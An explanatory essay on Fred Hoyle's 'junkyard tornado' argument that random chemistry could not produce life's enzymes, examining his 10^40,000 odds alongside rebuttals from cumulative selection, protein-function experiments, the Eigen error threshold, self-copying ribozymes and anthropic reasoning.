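# Hoyle's Junkyard Tornado: The Boeing 747 Argument Against Life by Chance

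## What Hoyle argued and how he reached one in 10^40,000

The junkyard tornado is an argument about the origin of life that the British astronomer Fred Hoyle (1915–2001) put forward in the early 1980s. Hoyle compared the chance that random chemistry produced life with the chance that a tornado sweeping through a junkyard would assemble a Boeing 747. He based the comparison on a calculation that put the chance of getting life's basic chemical machinery at random at one in 10^40,000, a number written as a one followed by 40,000 zeros. The argument is probably the most famous objection to abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Most biologists reject it, and some writers call it Hoyle's fallacy.

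Hoyle was an astrophysicist who turned to biology late in his career. He made his name by working out how stars build the heavier chemical elements. According to an obituary quoted in MacTutor's *Fred Hoyle*, that theory has since changed in detail but not in principle. He also helped develop the steady-state theory, which held that the universe had no beginning. Ćirković, in *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past*, calls the steady-state theory viable and quite popular until 1965, when the discovery of the cosmic microwave background led nearly all cosmologists to favour the Big Bang.

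Hoyle based his argument on enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and living things mainly use twenty kinds of them. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds and therefore what it does, if anything.

The idea behind the argument dates back at least to 45 BC, when Cicero wrote *On the Nature of the Gods*. In it, a Stoic speaker says that anyone who thinks the world arose from chance collisions of atoms should also believe that countless letters, thrown on the ground, could spell out Ennius's *Annals*, a long Latin epic. The speaker doubts that chance could produce even a single line.

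### The analogy in print

*Nature* reported Hoyle's comparison in November 1981, and *Could an intelligent alien predict earth's biochemistry?* (Freeland, 2007) reproduces the report. According to the report, Hoyle used the number 10^40,000 for the information content of the higher forms of life and said that evolution would need several Hubble times to yield such a result. A Hubble time is roughly the present age of the universe. He likened the chance of higher life forms emerging this way to the chance of a tornado in a junkyard assembling a Boeing 747. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a few tens of billions of years is far too short to make an event with odds of one in 10^40,000 likely. Either the reporter compressed Hoyle's reasoning or Hoyle had two different processes in mind.

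A month later Chandra Wickramasinghe, the Cardiff mathematician and astronomer who was Hoyle's closest collaborator, quoted the line in a letter to *The Times* of London, printed on 15 December. Wickramasinghe (1981) applied it to the idea that a random shuffling of molecules put life together, and added, "The aircraft had a creator and so might life." Hoyle published his own full version in 1983 in the popular book *The Intelligent Universe*. In the passage, as quoted in Ebon Musings' *The Tornado in the Junkyard*, a whirlwind passes through a junkyard where all the parts of a 747 lie scattered. The chance of finding the plane ready to fly afterwards is negligible, even with enough junkyards to fill the universe. By adding the extra junkyards, Hoyle denies in advance that more attempts would help.

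Later writers disagree about where the comparison began. Korthof (1999), who traced it through dozens of books, gives its origin as a 1982 radio lecture, but that cannot be right if *Nature* and *The Times* both carried the comparison in 1981. One book in his survey credits a typhoon version to Wickramasinghe in *New Scientist* in January 1982. Another attributes a version with a hurricane and a jumbo jet to *Lifecloud* (1978), by Hoyle and Wickramasinghe, which would make the image three years older than the *Nature* report. Other writers have changed the aircraft to a Boeing 707 or a Concorde.

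The versions also differ over what chance is supposed to have produced. *Nature* has "higher life forms", which sounds like an attack on the evolution of animals, while the letter to *The Times* is about how life began. Wickramasinghe's statement to an Arkansas court that December, *Evidence in the Trial at Arkansas* (1981), partly reconciles them. It claims that 99.99 per cent of the biochemistry of higher life was already in place when bacteria appeared. On that view, a bacterium and a horse need nearly the same enzymes, so the odds against one also apply to the other. The calculation itself concerns enzymes that microbes share with people, so it is best read as an argument about abiogenesis.

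### From dust grains to a deliberate act

Hoyle argued for panspermia, the hypothesis that life reached Earth from elsewhere in space, and reference works often present the tornado as an argument for it. But in an essay for the California Institute of Technology's magazine, in the same month as the *Nature* report, he explained why panspermia no longer satisfied him.

Hoyle (1981) begins his account in *The Universe* with interstellar dust. He and Wickramasinghe had spent years trying to match the way dust dims starlight, first with graphite, then with graphite coated in ice, then with metals and silicates. By elimination, they came to believe that the grains were largely organic. Comets could carry such material to Earth, so perhaps life's raw ingredients came from space. Then they began to read biology, and Hoyle encountered what he called the information problem. A protein's properties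 depend on the exact order of its amino acids, and nearly all orders are useless. Earth now seemed to him too small for chance to have found the right ones. He moved the origin of life to the comets and then to the whole galaxy, increasing the material available at each step. He also came to suspect that the dust grains were bacteria, since they are about the right size.

None of this satisfied Hoyle, who kept returning to the thought that the wrong ways of building even one enzyme outnumber the atoms in the universe. He remarked that the chemical industry does not find its products by throwing chemicals at random into a stewpot. A chemist who knew the right sequences could make them, and would need to be only slightly superhuman. He therefore concluded that it was better, meaning less likely to be wrong, to suppose "that the origin of life was a deliberate intellectual act". He ends the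 essay by extending the same suspicion to physics, citing an energy level in the carbon nucleus.

Hoyle argued for panspermia, but he also used the same number to argue for a designer. *Or did it drift in from without?* (Corliss, 1981) quotes a *New Scientist* article of that year in which Hoyle and Wickramasinghe gave odds of less than one in 10^40,000 as a reason to think that genes had evolved on a cosmic scale. The designer did not have to be supernatural. Wickramasinghe told *The Times* of a possible "cosmic genetic engineer" that had itself emerged naturally within the universe.

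Laid out in steps, the argument of late 1981 runs as follows:

1. Life needs about 2,000 specific enzymes.
2. Blind natural forces could have supplied them only by random assembly.
3. The chance that random assembly supplies them all is about one in 10^40,000.
4. No number of trials available in the universe makes up for odds that small.
5. So an intelligence explains the origin of life better than blind forces do.

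### Where the number comes from

Hoyle describes a typical enzyme as a chain of perhaps 200 links with 20 possibilities at each, which allows 20^200 chains, or about 10^260. If only one of them would do, and life needed 2,000 enzymes with equally strict requirements, the odds would be one in (10^260)^2,000, or 10^520,000, rather than Hoyle's one in 10^40,000. Accounts of the argument sometimes confuse this calculation with Hoyle's and give 10^40,000 as the odds against 2,000 exact chains of 200 amino acids, which is far too small.

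Hoyle dated his figure to a work of 1980, and its derivation appears in *Evolution from Space* (1981), which he wrote with Wickramasinghe. They reasoned that an enzyme needs a backbone that folds into a suitable shape and an active site, where the reaction takes place. They put the chance of the backbone at one in 10^15 and of the active site at one in 10^5, which together give one in 10^20 per enzyme. They let the rest of the chain vary freely. Carrier (2000), in *Bad Science, Worse Philosophy*, quotes them as saying that such a small probability "could be faced" by itself, but there are about two thousand enzymes, so the chance of getting them all is one in (10^20)^2,000, or one in 10^40,000.

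In court, Wickramasinghe reached the same total with a different calculation. He assumed that each of fifteen positions in an enzyme must hold one particular amino acid. That gives 20^15 combinations, or about 3 × 10^19. For 2,000 such enzymes, the total is roughly 10^39,000, which he rounded up to 10^40,000. Carrier's explanation, that twenty amino acids must be in exactly the right order, does not fit these numbers, because 20^20 is about 10^26.

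Hoyle had already conceded a good deal by allowing more than one sequence to work for each enzyme. In Wickramasinghe's version, 185 of the 200 positions are free to vary. Both men also left ordinary chemistry out of the calculation, so the figure of 10^40,000 assumes that chains form easily. Wickramasinghe told the court that joining two amino acids means removing a water molecule and supplying energy that a warm ocean lacks, but he then set the difficulty aside.

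### Testing the inputs

In 1998 the biologist Ian Musgrave published a much-cited list of five errors in calculations of this kind. He argued that people calculate the odds of forming a modern protein or a whole modern bacterium, assume a fixed number of proteins with fixed sequences, count trials one after another when many would run at once, misunderstand what a probability calculation means, and underestimate how many random sequences would work. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Probability of Abiogenesis FAQs*, which introduces Musgrave's essay, adds that the calculations would be irrelevant even if they were correct, because modern theories of abiogenesis do not require the event whose odds are being calculated.

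Hoyle took modern enzymes as the minimum for life. His 2,000 enzymes are found in organisms that have evolved for billions of years, and nothing shows that the first living thing needed so many, or any. In her exchange with Miller in *On the Origins of Life*, Helen Hansma maintains that the earliest stages of life needed no enzymes. The leading alternative to enzymes is RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, speed up reactions as enzymes do, and a speaker at a National Academies workshop cited evidence that life used a chemically enriched RNA before it had proteins. Modern enzymes are also larger than they need to be. Experimenters have cut the enzymes that attach amino acids to their carrier molecules down to about a fifth of their present size, and the fragments still speed up the same reactions considerably. Hoyle knew of the proposal that life started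 with simpler enzymes, but dismissed it as a way of hiding the improbability.

The number of enzymes strongly affects the result because it multiplies the exponent. In *Fred Hoyle's The Intelligent Universe*, a review of the 1983 book, Korthof (1999) suggests that the first life may have had as few as 500 genes. At Hoyle's odds per enzyme, that would give one in 10^10,000. Korthof also notes the view that the original genetic code used seven amino acids instead of twenty. Seven choices at each of fifteen positions give about 5 × 10^12 combinations per enzyme, so the odds for 2,000 enzymes would be roughly one in 10^25,000.

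The charge that Hoyle assumed fixed sequences is only partly right. He allowed each enzyme to vary but kept the list of enzymes fixed. According to Korthof, he defended the list by arguing that the properties of carbon determine which 2,000 reactions life must use, so no other biochemistry is possible. Even if he was right about the reactions, proteins unlike the present ones might still be able to speed them up. Korthof's website, Was Darwin Wrong?, discusses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's version of the question, which is how likely it is to find *any* set of enzymes that does the 2,000 jobs. It describes a simple artificial protein that behaves like haemoglobin but is unrelated to it.

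Hoyle understood the principle. In a February 1981 preface to a work on quasars, reprinted on the *Non Fiction* page of a website devoted to him, he imagines a golfer whose ball lands on a particular tuft of grass. The odds against that tuft are tremendous, but the result should surprise nobody because the ball had to land on one of very many tufts. For enzymes, the corresponding question is how many of the possible amino acid sequences would have worked.

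Hoyle also treated the enzymes as independent when he multiplied 2,000 probabilities together, assuming that finding one didn't help find the next. But enzymes come in families, and the twenty or so that attach amino acids to their carriers fall into two. If the members of each family descend from a common ancestor, two chance events may have been enough (one in 10^40), whereas Hoyle's method requires twenty (one in 10^400).

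### Unequal building blocks

Hoyle and Wickramasinghe gave all twenty amino acids the same frequency, but natural processes make them in unequal amounts. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations Concerning the Origin of Life* (2014), Christoph Adami, a physicist who works on evolution, calculates how much difference this could make. He measures the information in a working molecule as an equivalent number of fully specified positions. If a working chain built from D kinds of building block has information I, the chance of hitting on one at random is D^−I. For a chain of length L with equal frequencies, I = L(1 − H_b), where H_b measures how much an average position varies among working molecules, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (freely). If the surroundings supply some building blocks more often than others, random chains vary less to begin with, so a smaller value H_a replaces the 1 and I becomes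 L(H_a − H_b).

Adami's example is a protein-cutting enzyme from HIV, 99 amino acids long, with about 75 positions' worth of information. With equal frequencies the chance of finding it is 20^−75, about 3 × 10^−98. Lower H_a from 1 to 0.5 and the chance becomes about 7 × 10^−34, a gain of 64 orders of magnitude. (The paper prints both probabilities about a hundred times too large, but the ratio is right.)

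A computer experiment supports Adami's formula. In Avida, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves and mutate, the simplest self-copier Adami considers contains information equivalent to 15 instructions, each chosen from 26, so a blind search should succeed about once in 10^21 tries. Matt Rupp and colleagues instead generated 200 million random programs using the instruction frequencies found in evolved self-copiers. Ten could copy themselves, which is close to the rate the formula predicts.

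Adami warns that biased frequencies improve the odds only if they resemble the composition of the working molecule, and Rupp's team took theirs from programs that already worked. Natural chemistry outside living things does not make the heavier amino acids at all. For Wickramasinghe's fifteen fixed positions, the odds would improve from one in 3 × 10^19 to one in 3 × 10^10 if each position required an amino acid that made up a fifth of the mixture, but worsen to one in 3 × 10^34 if each required one that made up a two-hundredth. Equal frequencies are certainly wrong, but nobody can say whether they make the odds look better or worse than they were without knowing the first molecule and the mixture it came from.

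### How common are working proteins?

Hoyle's one in 10^20 amounts to a guess at the functional fraction, the share of all possible sequences of a given length that perform a given task. Experimenters have since tried to measure this fraction.

Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak (2001) made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with eighty amino acids in random order, and looked for any that would bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Each protein stayed attached to the RNA that encoded it, so they could copy whatever stuck to ATP and repeat the search. Adami reports that they found four ATP-binding proteins, or about one in 10^12. Keefe and Szostak estimated one in 10^11 after allowing for losses during the experiment.

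Douglas Axe (2004) started with an existing enzyme, a beta-lactamase, which bacteria use to destroy penicillin. He took a weakened version, replaced clusters of ten amino acids with random ones that kept the original pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling units, and tested whether the enzyme still worked. From four such experiments, he estimated that one in 10^64 sequences with the right pattern would form a working unit of about 150 amino acids. He concluded that the share of all sequences that perform a specific function might be as low as one in 10^77.

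The two results are more than sixty orders of magnitude apart, mostly because they measure different things. Binding ATP is much easier than breaking a particular chemical bond. Keefe and Szostak counted successes in a random sample, which can reveal only functions common enough to turn up in a few trillion tries. Axe extrapolated from small patches of one enzyme to all of sequence space, so any error in measuring the patches compounds. He also used a weakened enzyme, which may tolerate fewer changes than a robust one. Hubert Yockey's estimate for cytochrome c, a small protein that cells use in respiration, falls in between. Carrier gives it as 2 × 10^−44, and objects that a quite different protein could do the same job in another biosphere.

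None of these is a measurement of what the first living thing needed. They do show what happens to Hoyle's total when a different functional fraction goes into it:

| Source of the odds | One enzyme | All 2,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| One exact chain of 200 | 1 in 10^260 | 1 in 10^520,000 |
| Axe, beta-lactamase | 1 in 10^77 | 1 in 10^154,000 |
| Yockey, cytochrome c | 1 in 5 × 10^43 | 1 in 10^87,000 |
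| Hoyle and Wickramasinghe | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^40,000 |
| Keefe and Szostak, ATP binding | 1 in 10^11 | 1 in 10^22,000 |

Hoyle's guess falls inside the measured range, nearer the end where usable enzymes are more common. A different guess would change the conclusion little. Even if one random chain in a thousand made a usable enzyme, which is far more than anyone has found, the odds against getting all 2,000 would still be one in 10^6,000. Hoyle himself thought the odds against a single enzyme were not prohibitive. The total is out of reach because he required every enzyme to turn up in the same random trial, which raises the probability for one enzyme to the power of 2,000.

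## Whether life had to be assembled in a single step

The best-known reply to Hoyle rejects the assumption that everything must come together in a single random trial. Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), calls the junkyard comparison a "memorable misunderstanding" of natural selection. John Maynard Smith, another British evolutionary biologist, replied more briefly that year to a variant with a Boeing 707. Korthof quotes him as saying that "no biologist imagines that complex structures arise in a single step". The origin of the label "Hoyle's fallacy" is uncertain, and Dawkins does not use it in his passage on the 747.

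Dawkins accepts this kind of arithmetic. He does a similar calculation for one of the four chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, and puts the chance of getting it by luck at about one in 10^190. But he objects that the calculation assumes what he calls single-step selection, in which each attempt starts afresh and draws a complete chain at random. He argues that evolution works instead by cumulative selection, in which things copy themselves with small variations and each round starts from what survived the last.

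### The weasel program

To compare the two procedures, Dawkins wrote a computer program whose target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 capital letters and the space), so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A program that types 28 random characters and starts over after each failure has about one chance in 10^40 of success on each try.

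The cumulative version also starts with a random string. The program copies the string repeatedly, with a small chance of error at each character. It then compares the copies with the target line and keeps the closest one, however slight the improvement, as the parent of the next generation. Dawkins reports three runs, which reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. After 30 generations the first run had produced METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, with four characters wrong. A random string has about one character right, so the first run had gained about three correct characters every four generations.

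A faster version of the program finished in 11 seconds. Dawkins estimates that the same computer, drawing whole strings at random, would need about 10^30 years. Random drawing takes so much longer because the odds against getting all 28 characters right at once multiply, whereas under cumulative selection the waiting times for each character add up. Someone who guessed each character separately, and kept each one once it was right, would need 27 guesses per character on average, or 756 in total. The program as Dawkins describes it does not lock correct characters in place, but a copy that loses one is less likely to be the closest to the target and become the next parent.

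The obvious objection is that Dawkins put the answer into the program before it ran. He admits this about a page after reporting the results. He writes that the model is misleading because it judges every generation by its resemblance to a distant target, while evolution has no long-term goal. In nature, what matters is whether an organism survives and reproduces in the short term. He then describes a second program, in which "genes" control the growth of a branching figure. It has no target picture, but a person still picks which offspring will breed.

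The weasel program shows how fast cumulative selection works when partial success is an advantage. It does not show whether partial success on the way to an enzyme is an advantage in nature, a question Hoyle had already raised.

### Hoyle's "deceitful answer"

In his 1981 essay, five years before Dawkins's book, Hoyle considered the suggestion that life began with much smaller enzymes, simple enough to arise by chance, which then evolved into the modern ones. He called this a "deceitful answer" because it did not explain what in the environment drives simple enzymes towards complex ones. Without that explanation, the answer only moves the improbability of the right sequences into the environment and leaves it uncounted.

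The charge is fair against the weasel program. Specifying one string out of 10^40 takes about 133 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and Dawkins supplied all of them when he typed in the target phrase.

It works less well against natural selection, because an environment tests whether a sequence works and contains no list of correct ones. Keefe and Szostak, for instance, only had to check whether a protein stuck to ATP, and didn't need to know what such a protein would look like. In the sixth chapter of his book, Dawkins describes fragments of RNA that, given an enzyme that copies them, evolve repeatedly towards the same end point, even though the odds of drawing it at random seem vanishingly small. Nobody specifies that end point in advance. The sequences that get copied faster take over after many rounds.

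Hoyle was still right that the information has to come from somewhere. Selection takes it from the environment through differences in survival, but only under certain conditions.

Cumulative selection requires heredity. Dawkins explains this with clouds, which sometimes look like a weasel or a camel and sometimes break up into smaller "daughter" clouds. Cumulative selection cannot act on them because a daughter cloud resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other cloud. A cloud's chance of leaving daughters would also have to depend on its shape.

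The other condition for cumulative selection is a path of workable intermediates. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each shows why. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred attempts. If nothing clicks until all ten are right, the thief may need ten billion, and keeping the best attempt so far doesn't help because all the wrong ones are equally bad. If enzymes were like the second lock, cumulative selection would do no better than Hoyle's tornado.

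For organisms that already exist, biologists have good reason to think that many such paths are open. A rudimentary eye that detects only the direction of a predator is better than none. Dawkins also borrows an argument from the statistician R. A. Fisher about a microscope slightly out of focus. If the lens is a tenth of an inch too low, moving it a hundredth of an inch at random has an even chance of improving the picture, while moving it an inch in either direction makes the picture worse. An animal that has survived to breed must already be fairly well adapted, so small random changes have a reasonable chance of helping and large ones have almost none.

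Dawkins uses Hoyle's image to describe what he calls a "Boeing 747 macromutation", a single mutation that would produce a complete eye where there had been bare skin. He agrees that this is about as unlikely as a tornado assembling an aircraft. He contrasts it with the stretched DC-8, an airliner that engineers made by lengthening an earlier model. The change was large, but most of what they added repeated parts the earlier model already had. Snakes gained vertebrae in a similar way, each with its own nerves, muscles and blood vessels, because the genetic instructions for building one segment already existed.

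In *Mathematics of Evolution*, which he wrote in the 1980s and published in 1999, Hoyle worked through the equations of population genetics and concluded that Darwin's theory is right on the small scale but not on the large one. He thought selection could adjust a species but not build anything fundamentally new. Biologists usually answer that evolution rarely builds anything from nothing. Eugene Koonin, in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* (2007), lists two of the ways around the problem: evolution can duplicate a stretch of the genome, leaving the spare copy free to change, and it can put a feature that arose as a by-product to a new use. Both give selection existing material to work with, but both also assume a genome that is already being copied.

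### Before the first replicator

Hoyle used the tornado analogy against abiogenesis, where the reply from cumulative selection is much weaker. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF002.1*, an entry in a catalogue of creationist arguments, calls the analogy irrelevant to evolution, which modifies existing structures, but concedes that it is more applicable to the origin of life. The entry also objects that order often arises spontaneously, as it does in a tornado. That is true, but a tornado has nothing like an enzyme's exact sequence, which is the kind of order Hoyle was asking about. Korthof argues that Darwinian processes can improve life once it exists, but that whether they can create the first living cell is another question.

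Dawkins concedes that his theory cannot avoid "a single-step chance event in the origin of cumulative selection itself". This is a difficulty because the only copying systems we know are complicated. A photocopier can copy its own blueprints but cannot come into existence by itself, and the machinery that copies DNA looks like the product of a long period of cumulative selection, which could not have begun until something was being copied. Dallas Willard presses this objection in *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, suggesting that Dawkins needs a "blind watchmaker maker".

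To illustrate how life could have begun without being assembled in a single step, Dawkins uses a theory from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first replicators were mineral crystals such as silicates. In his theory, organic molecules arose later, copied themselves better, and took over. Cairns-Smith compared this to building a stone arch without mortar, which is easy if you first pile up stones to support it and then remove them. The finished arch looks impossible to build one stone at a time because the supports have gone. Dawkins gave the theory only a sporting chance of being right, and nobody has demonstrated cumulative selection in mineral crystals. Still, the comparison shows why we can infer little from the complexity of modern copying machinery about how complex the first replicator had to be.

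### The Eigen limit

A replicator has to copy itself accurately enough for selection to act on the copies. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in the 1970s how accurate the copying must be. In Koonin's simple version, the error rate per letter times the number of letters in the genome gives the average number of errors per copy, which must stay safely below one. If it is much higher, most copies differ from their parent and the lineage loses whatever selection had gained.

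Suppose a molecule copies RNA with 99 per cent accuracy per letter. Copies of a 50-letter genome then contain half an error on average, and about 60 per cent of them are perfect. Copies of a 500-letter genome contain five errors on average, and fewer than one in a hundred is perfect.

The threshold is only roughly one error per copy because it also depends on how much better the original is than its mutants. Suppose the original leaves σ times as many copies as they do. It can then persist if σ(1 − u)^L is greater than 1, where u is the error rate per letter and L is the length. For small error rates, uL must be less than the natural logarithm of σ. A tenfold advantage raises the limit only to 2.3 errors per copy, so even a very successful molecule cannot be much longer than the simple rule allows.

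This creates a circle, because accurate copying needs a good catalyst, a good catalyst seems to need a long sequence, and a long sequence survives only if copying is already accurate. RNA viruses are among the simplest systems that copy a genome today. Koonin puts their error rate at about one in a thousand letters, which they achieve with a protein catalyst of at least 300 amino acids. Three letters of RNA encode each amino acid, so encoding 300 takes 900 letters. At the viruses' error rate, copying those 900 letters produces about 0.9 errors, just inside the limit. At one error in a hundred, it would produce nine. These figures leave out the far larger machinery that translates RNA into protein.

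Once replication is under way, a small improvement in copying accuracy allows a longer genome, and some of the extra length may improve accuracy further, allowing a still longer genome. How the first molecule copied itself accurately enough to start this process remains unsolved.

### How far RNA has come

The most popular proposal is that RNA both carried the sequence and copied it, so proteins would not have been needed at the start. Koonin was pessimistic about this in 2007. The best copying ribozymes of the time could add only about ten letters to a strand, and they worked very slowly and made at least ten times too many errors. He turned instead to the idea that in an infinite universe, even extremely unlikely events happen somewhere.

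In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA* (2024), Nikolaos Papastavrou, David Horning and Gerald Joyce used ribozymes to copy a smaller ribozyme that cuts RNA. They ran the experiment with two copying ribozymes, one more accurate than the other, and in each round kept the copies that could still cut. With the less accurate one, the population drifted towards random sequences and soon lost the ability to cut, but with the more accurate one, it kept the ability and evolved variants that were easier to copy. The experiment demonstrated the Eigen limit in a test tube, using RNA to copy RNA. However, the copying ribozymes were themselves products of long laboratory evolution, and they did not copy themselves.

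Edoardo Gianni, Philipp Holliger and colleagues came closer to self-copying in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026). Starting from pools of random RNA, they found QT45, a ribozyme only 45 letters long. It joins ready-made pieces of three letters each, in slightly alkaline ice. Copying an RNA strand means building its complement, then using that complement as the template for a new copy, and QT45 can carry out both stages. It is very slow, yielding about 0.2 per cent in 72 days, and the experimenters had to supply the right set of pieces for it to make the copy of itself.

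QT45 does not yet satisfy Eigen's condition. When it makes its complementary strand, it gets 94.1 per cent of the letters right, so a 45-letter strand has about 2.7 errors on average and only 6 or 7 strands in a hundred are perfect. To persist, QT45 would have to leave about fifteen times as many copies as its mutants. The result still matters for Hoyle's argument because the molecule is so short. There are about 10^27 RNA sequences of 45 letters, and one molecule of each would weigh roughly thirty tonnes. A laboratory can search only a minute fraction of them, so finding a copier suggests that such sequences are far more common than one in 10^27.

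Another proposal does not require a self-copying molecule at the start. In the autocatalytic sets that Stuart Kauffman described in 1986, each molecule speeds up the formation of another, so that the set as a whole reproduces. Robert Endres, in *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), explains that in mathematical models such sets appear suddenly once the mixture of chemicals is diverse enough. They could build up useful functions before accurate copying existed, which would ease Eigen's problem. But a set would also have to pass on its variations for cumulative selection to begin.

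### Two bits a year

Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, addresses the gap before the first replicator by estimating how much information a protocell (a primitive first cell) needed and how quickly chemistry could have supplied it.

Endres puts the information required for life at about 10^9 bits. Most of that comes from a computer model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome. The model's compressed code takes up about 140 megabytes, while the bacterium's genes account for only about a million bits. Over the 500 million years that Endres allows for life to begin, a billion bits averages about two bits a year.

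To estimate the supply, he assumes that the early chemical mixture held 10^5 to 10^6 kinds of small molecule, each worth about 10 bits, which gives at most about 10^7 bits. A complex molecule lasts about a day, or 10^5 seconds, before it breaks down. Dividing the bits by the seconds gives a supply of roughly 100 bits a second. This is more than a billion times the requirement, so the required information could still have accumulated in time even if nearly all of the supply were lost.

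Endres nevertheless calls the barriers formidable, because that comparison assumes steady progress. Real chemistry also goes backwards when useful molecules fall apart. He therefore models the process as a random walk that moves in one direction for a persistence time τ, then picks a new direction at random. At speed v, accumulating I bits takes I²/(2v²τ). At two bits a year, the walk finishes within 500 million years only if it keeps each direction for 250 million years. With a persistence time of one year, it takes about ten million times the present age of the universe.

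The choice of speed carries this result. Endres sets v to the two bits a year that a process moving steadily forward would need, not the 100 bits a second that his own estimate says is available. A walk that wastes much of its time going backwards obviously cannot finish on schedule at the minimum speed. His formula gives very different answers at the higher speed:

| Speed of the walk | Persistence time | Time to reach 10^9 bits |
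|---|---|---|
| 2 bits a year | 1 second | about 10^24 years |
| 2 bits a year | 1 year | about 10^17 years |
| 2 bits a year | 250 million years | 500 million years |
| 100 bits a second | 1 second | about 1.6 million years |
| 100 bits a second | 1 day | about 18 years |

The last two rows are no more realistic than the first two, since they assume that chemistry uses every available bit. If each direction lasted a day, a speed of about 0.02 bits a second, less than a five-thousandth of the supply, would be enough to finish in 500 million years. Nobody knows whether early chemistry managed that. Endres describes his estimates as crude, and asks where the direction came from and what preserved useful structures before life could correct errors. He leaves open the possibility that another civilisation seeded the Earth, though he thinks it adds complexity without explaining much.

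His billion bits have the same problem as Hoyle's 2,000 enzymes, because they describe a modern bacterium. Endres thinks the figure for the computer model is almost certainly too high, and mentions a lower bound of 10^5 to 10^6 bits for a network that could make simple decisions. Cumulative selection could begin with much less, since it needs only a replicator. Specifying a 45-letter RNA sequence such as QT45 takes 90 bits. But QT45 works only when chemists make its three-letter pieces, purify them and keep the ice at the right temperature, and nobody has worked out how many bits that help is equivalent to.

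## How the number of trials and the selection of observers change the argument

The first replicator, whatever it was, had to arise by chance, and the number of attempts matters as much as the odds of each one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, the chance of rolling at least one six rises from 17 per cent with one throw of a die to 52 per cent with four. For rare events, the chance is roughly Np while Np is well below one, and it reaches about 63 per cent after 1/p attempts. A one-in-a-million event will therefore probably happen within a million attempts and almost certainly within ten million.

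### More places to try

Hoyle roughly estimated that moving the origin of life away from Earth increased the number of trials by perhaps a factor of a million for the comets, and another 100,000 million for the rest of the galaxy. Together these factors multiply the number of trials by 10^17, which raises a chance of 10^−40,000 to 10^−39,983. The observable universe has about 10^11 times as many stars as our galaxy, so including all of it raises the chance to 10^−39,972. Hoyle was right that more trials do not help at these odds.

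His factors compare other places with the Earth and leave out the number of attempts on Earth. Koonin gives a deliberately exaggerated count for the whole observable universe. He assumes 10^21 habitable planets, each with 5 × 10^22 cubic centimetres of suitable surroundings, where every cubic centimetre produces one new RNA molecule per second for ten billion years, making about 10^61 molecules in total. If each molecule were an attempt at all 2,000 of Hoyle's enzymes, the chance of success would still be only 10^−39,939. But at Hoyle's odds of one in 10^20 per enzyme, 10^61 attempts would be enough to get three enzymes in the same attempt, though far too few to get four.

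Ćirković finds a fault in Hoyle's reasoning. Panspermia enlarges the region of space and time in which life could arise by chance, but that region is still finite, whereas the universe of Hoyle's own steady-state theory is infinite in both. In infinitely many independent trials, anything with a fixed probability above zero will happen, so Hoyle's cosmology would have supplied all the trials he needed. It would also have created a difficulty that the physicist Paul Davies raised in 1978 against a similar eternal model. He argued that an infinitely old universe ought to contain technological civilisations of unlimited age, and we see no trace of any.

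Panspermia also requires life to survive the journey. Hoyle thought that interstellar dust grains might be bacteria, but bare cells do not last long in space. Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, cites an experiment on the International Space Station which suggests that a millimetre-thick pellet of dried, radiation-resistant bacteria could survive for two to eight years in interplanetary space. Longer trips require a shield of rock. Turyshev estimates the expected number of times that such rocks seeded the Earth at about 3 × 10^−5 for those from stars in the Sun's birth cluster and 5 × 10^−10 for those from the rest of the galaxy. Both figures assume that any microbes that arrived established themselves. Turyshev concludes that early Mars is the only serious outside source, partly because about 1 per cent of the rock knocked off Mars by impacts can reach Earth within 16,000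 years. These limits apply to the spread of life, not its origin, but they leave little of Hoyle's factor of 10^17, because adding Mars to the Earth only doubles the number of planets.

### Why observers find themselves where life began

Trials on distant planets can still matter to the argument, even if nothing travels from one planet to another. People could only have evolved on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are. As Brewer (2008) points out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, if only one planet had intelligent life, we would be on it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places and histories with observers can be observed. Similarly, nobody can work out the odds of winning a lottery by counting the guests at a reunion of lottery winners.

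The relevant chance is that life begins on at least one planet, which may be far higher than the chance that it begins on a planet chosen in advance. The selection effect explains why we live on a planet where life began, if there is one, but it does not make life more likely to begin. An explanation by chance therefore still requires enough planets to make it likely that life begins on at least one of them.

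Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, calculates how many stars it would take to produce life once if the first replicator was an RNA chain that grew at random. In his model, building blocks join chains on clay one at a time, and they run out before most chains have more than a few units. The chance of reaching 40 units is about one in 40 factorial (40 × 39 × 38 and so on), or one in 10^48. The chain also needs the right sequence, and Totani assumes that only one of the 4^40 possible sequences works, a chance of about one in 10^24. He also assumes 10^25 building blocks per planet, one round of growth a year for 500 million years, and one habitable planet for every ten stars. That gives about 10^33 attempts per star, so one success requires about 10^39 stars.

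The observable universe has only about 10^22 stars, but most cosmologists think the universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion, and extends well beyond what we can see. If inflation lasted just long enough to explain why the observable universe is so uniform, it would have produced a region about as large as the part we see. Totani argues that it would be a strange coincidence if inflation had stopped just then. If it lasted twice as long, the region would have 10^78 times the volume and about 10^100 stars.

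| Region | Stars | Longest working RNA expected |
|---|---|---|
| One planetary system | 1 | 21 units |
| Our galaxy | 10^11 | 27 units |
| Observable universe | 10^22 | 32 units |
| Inflation at twice the minimum | 10^100 | 66 units |
| Inflation at three times the minimum | 10^178 | 97 units |

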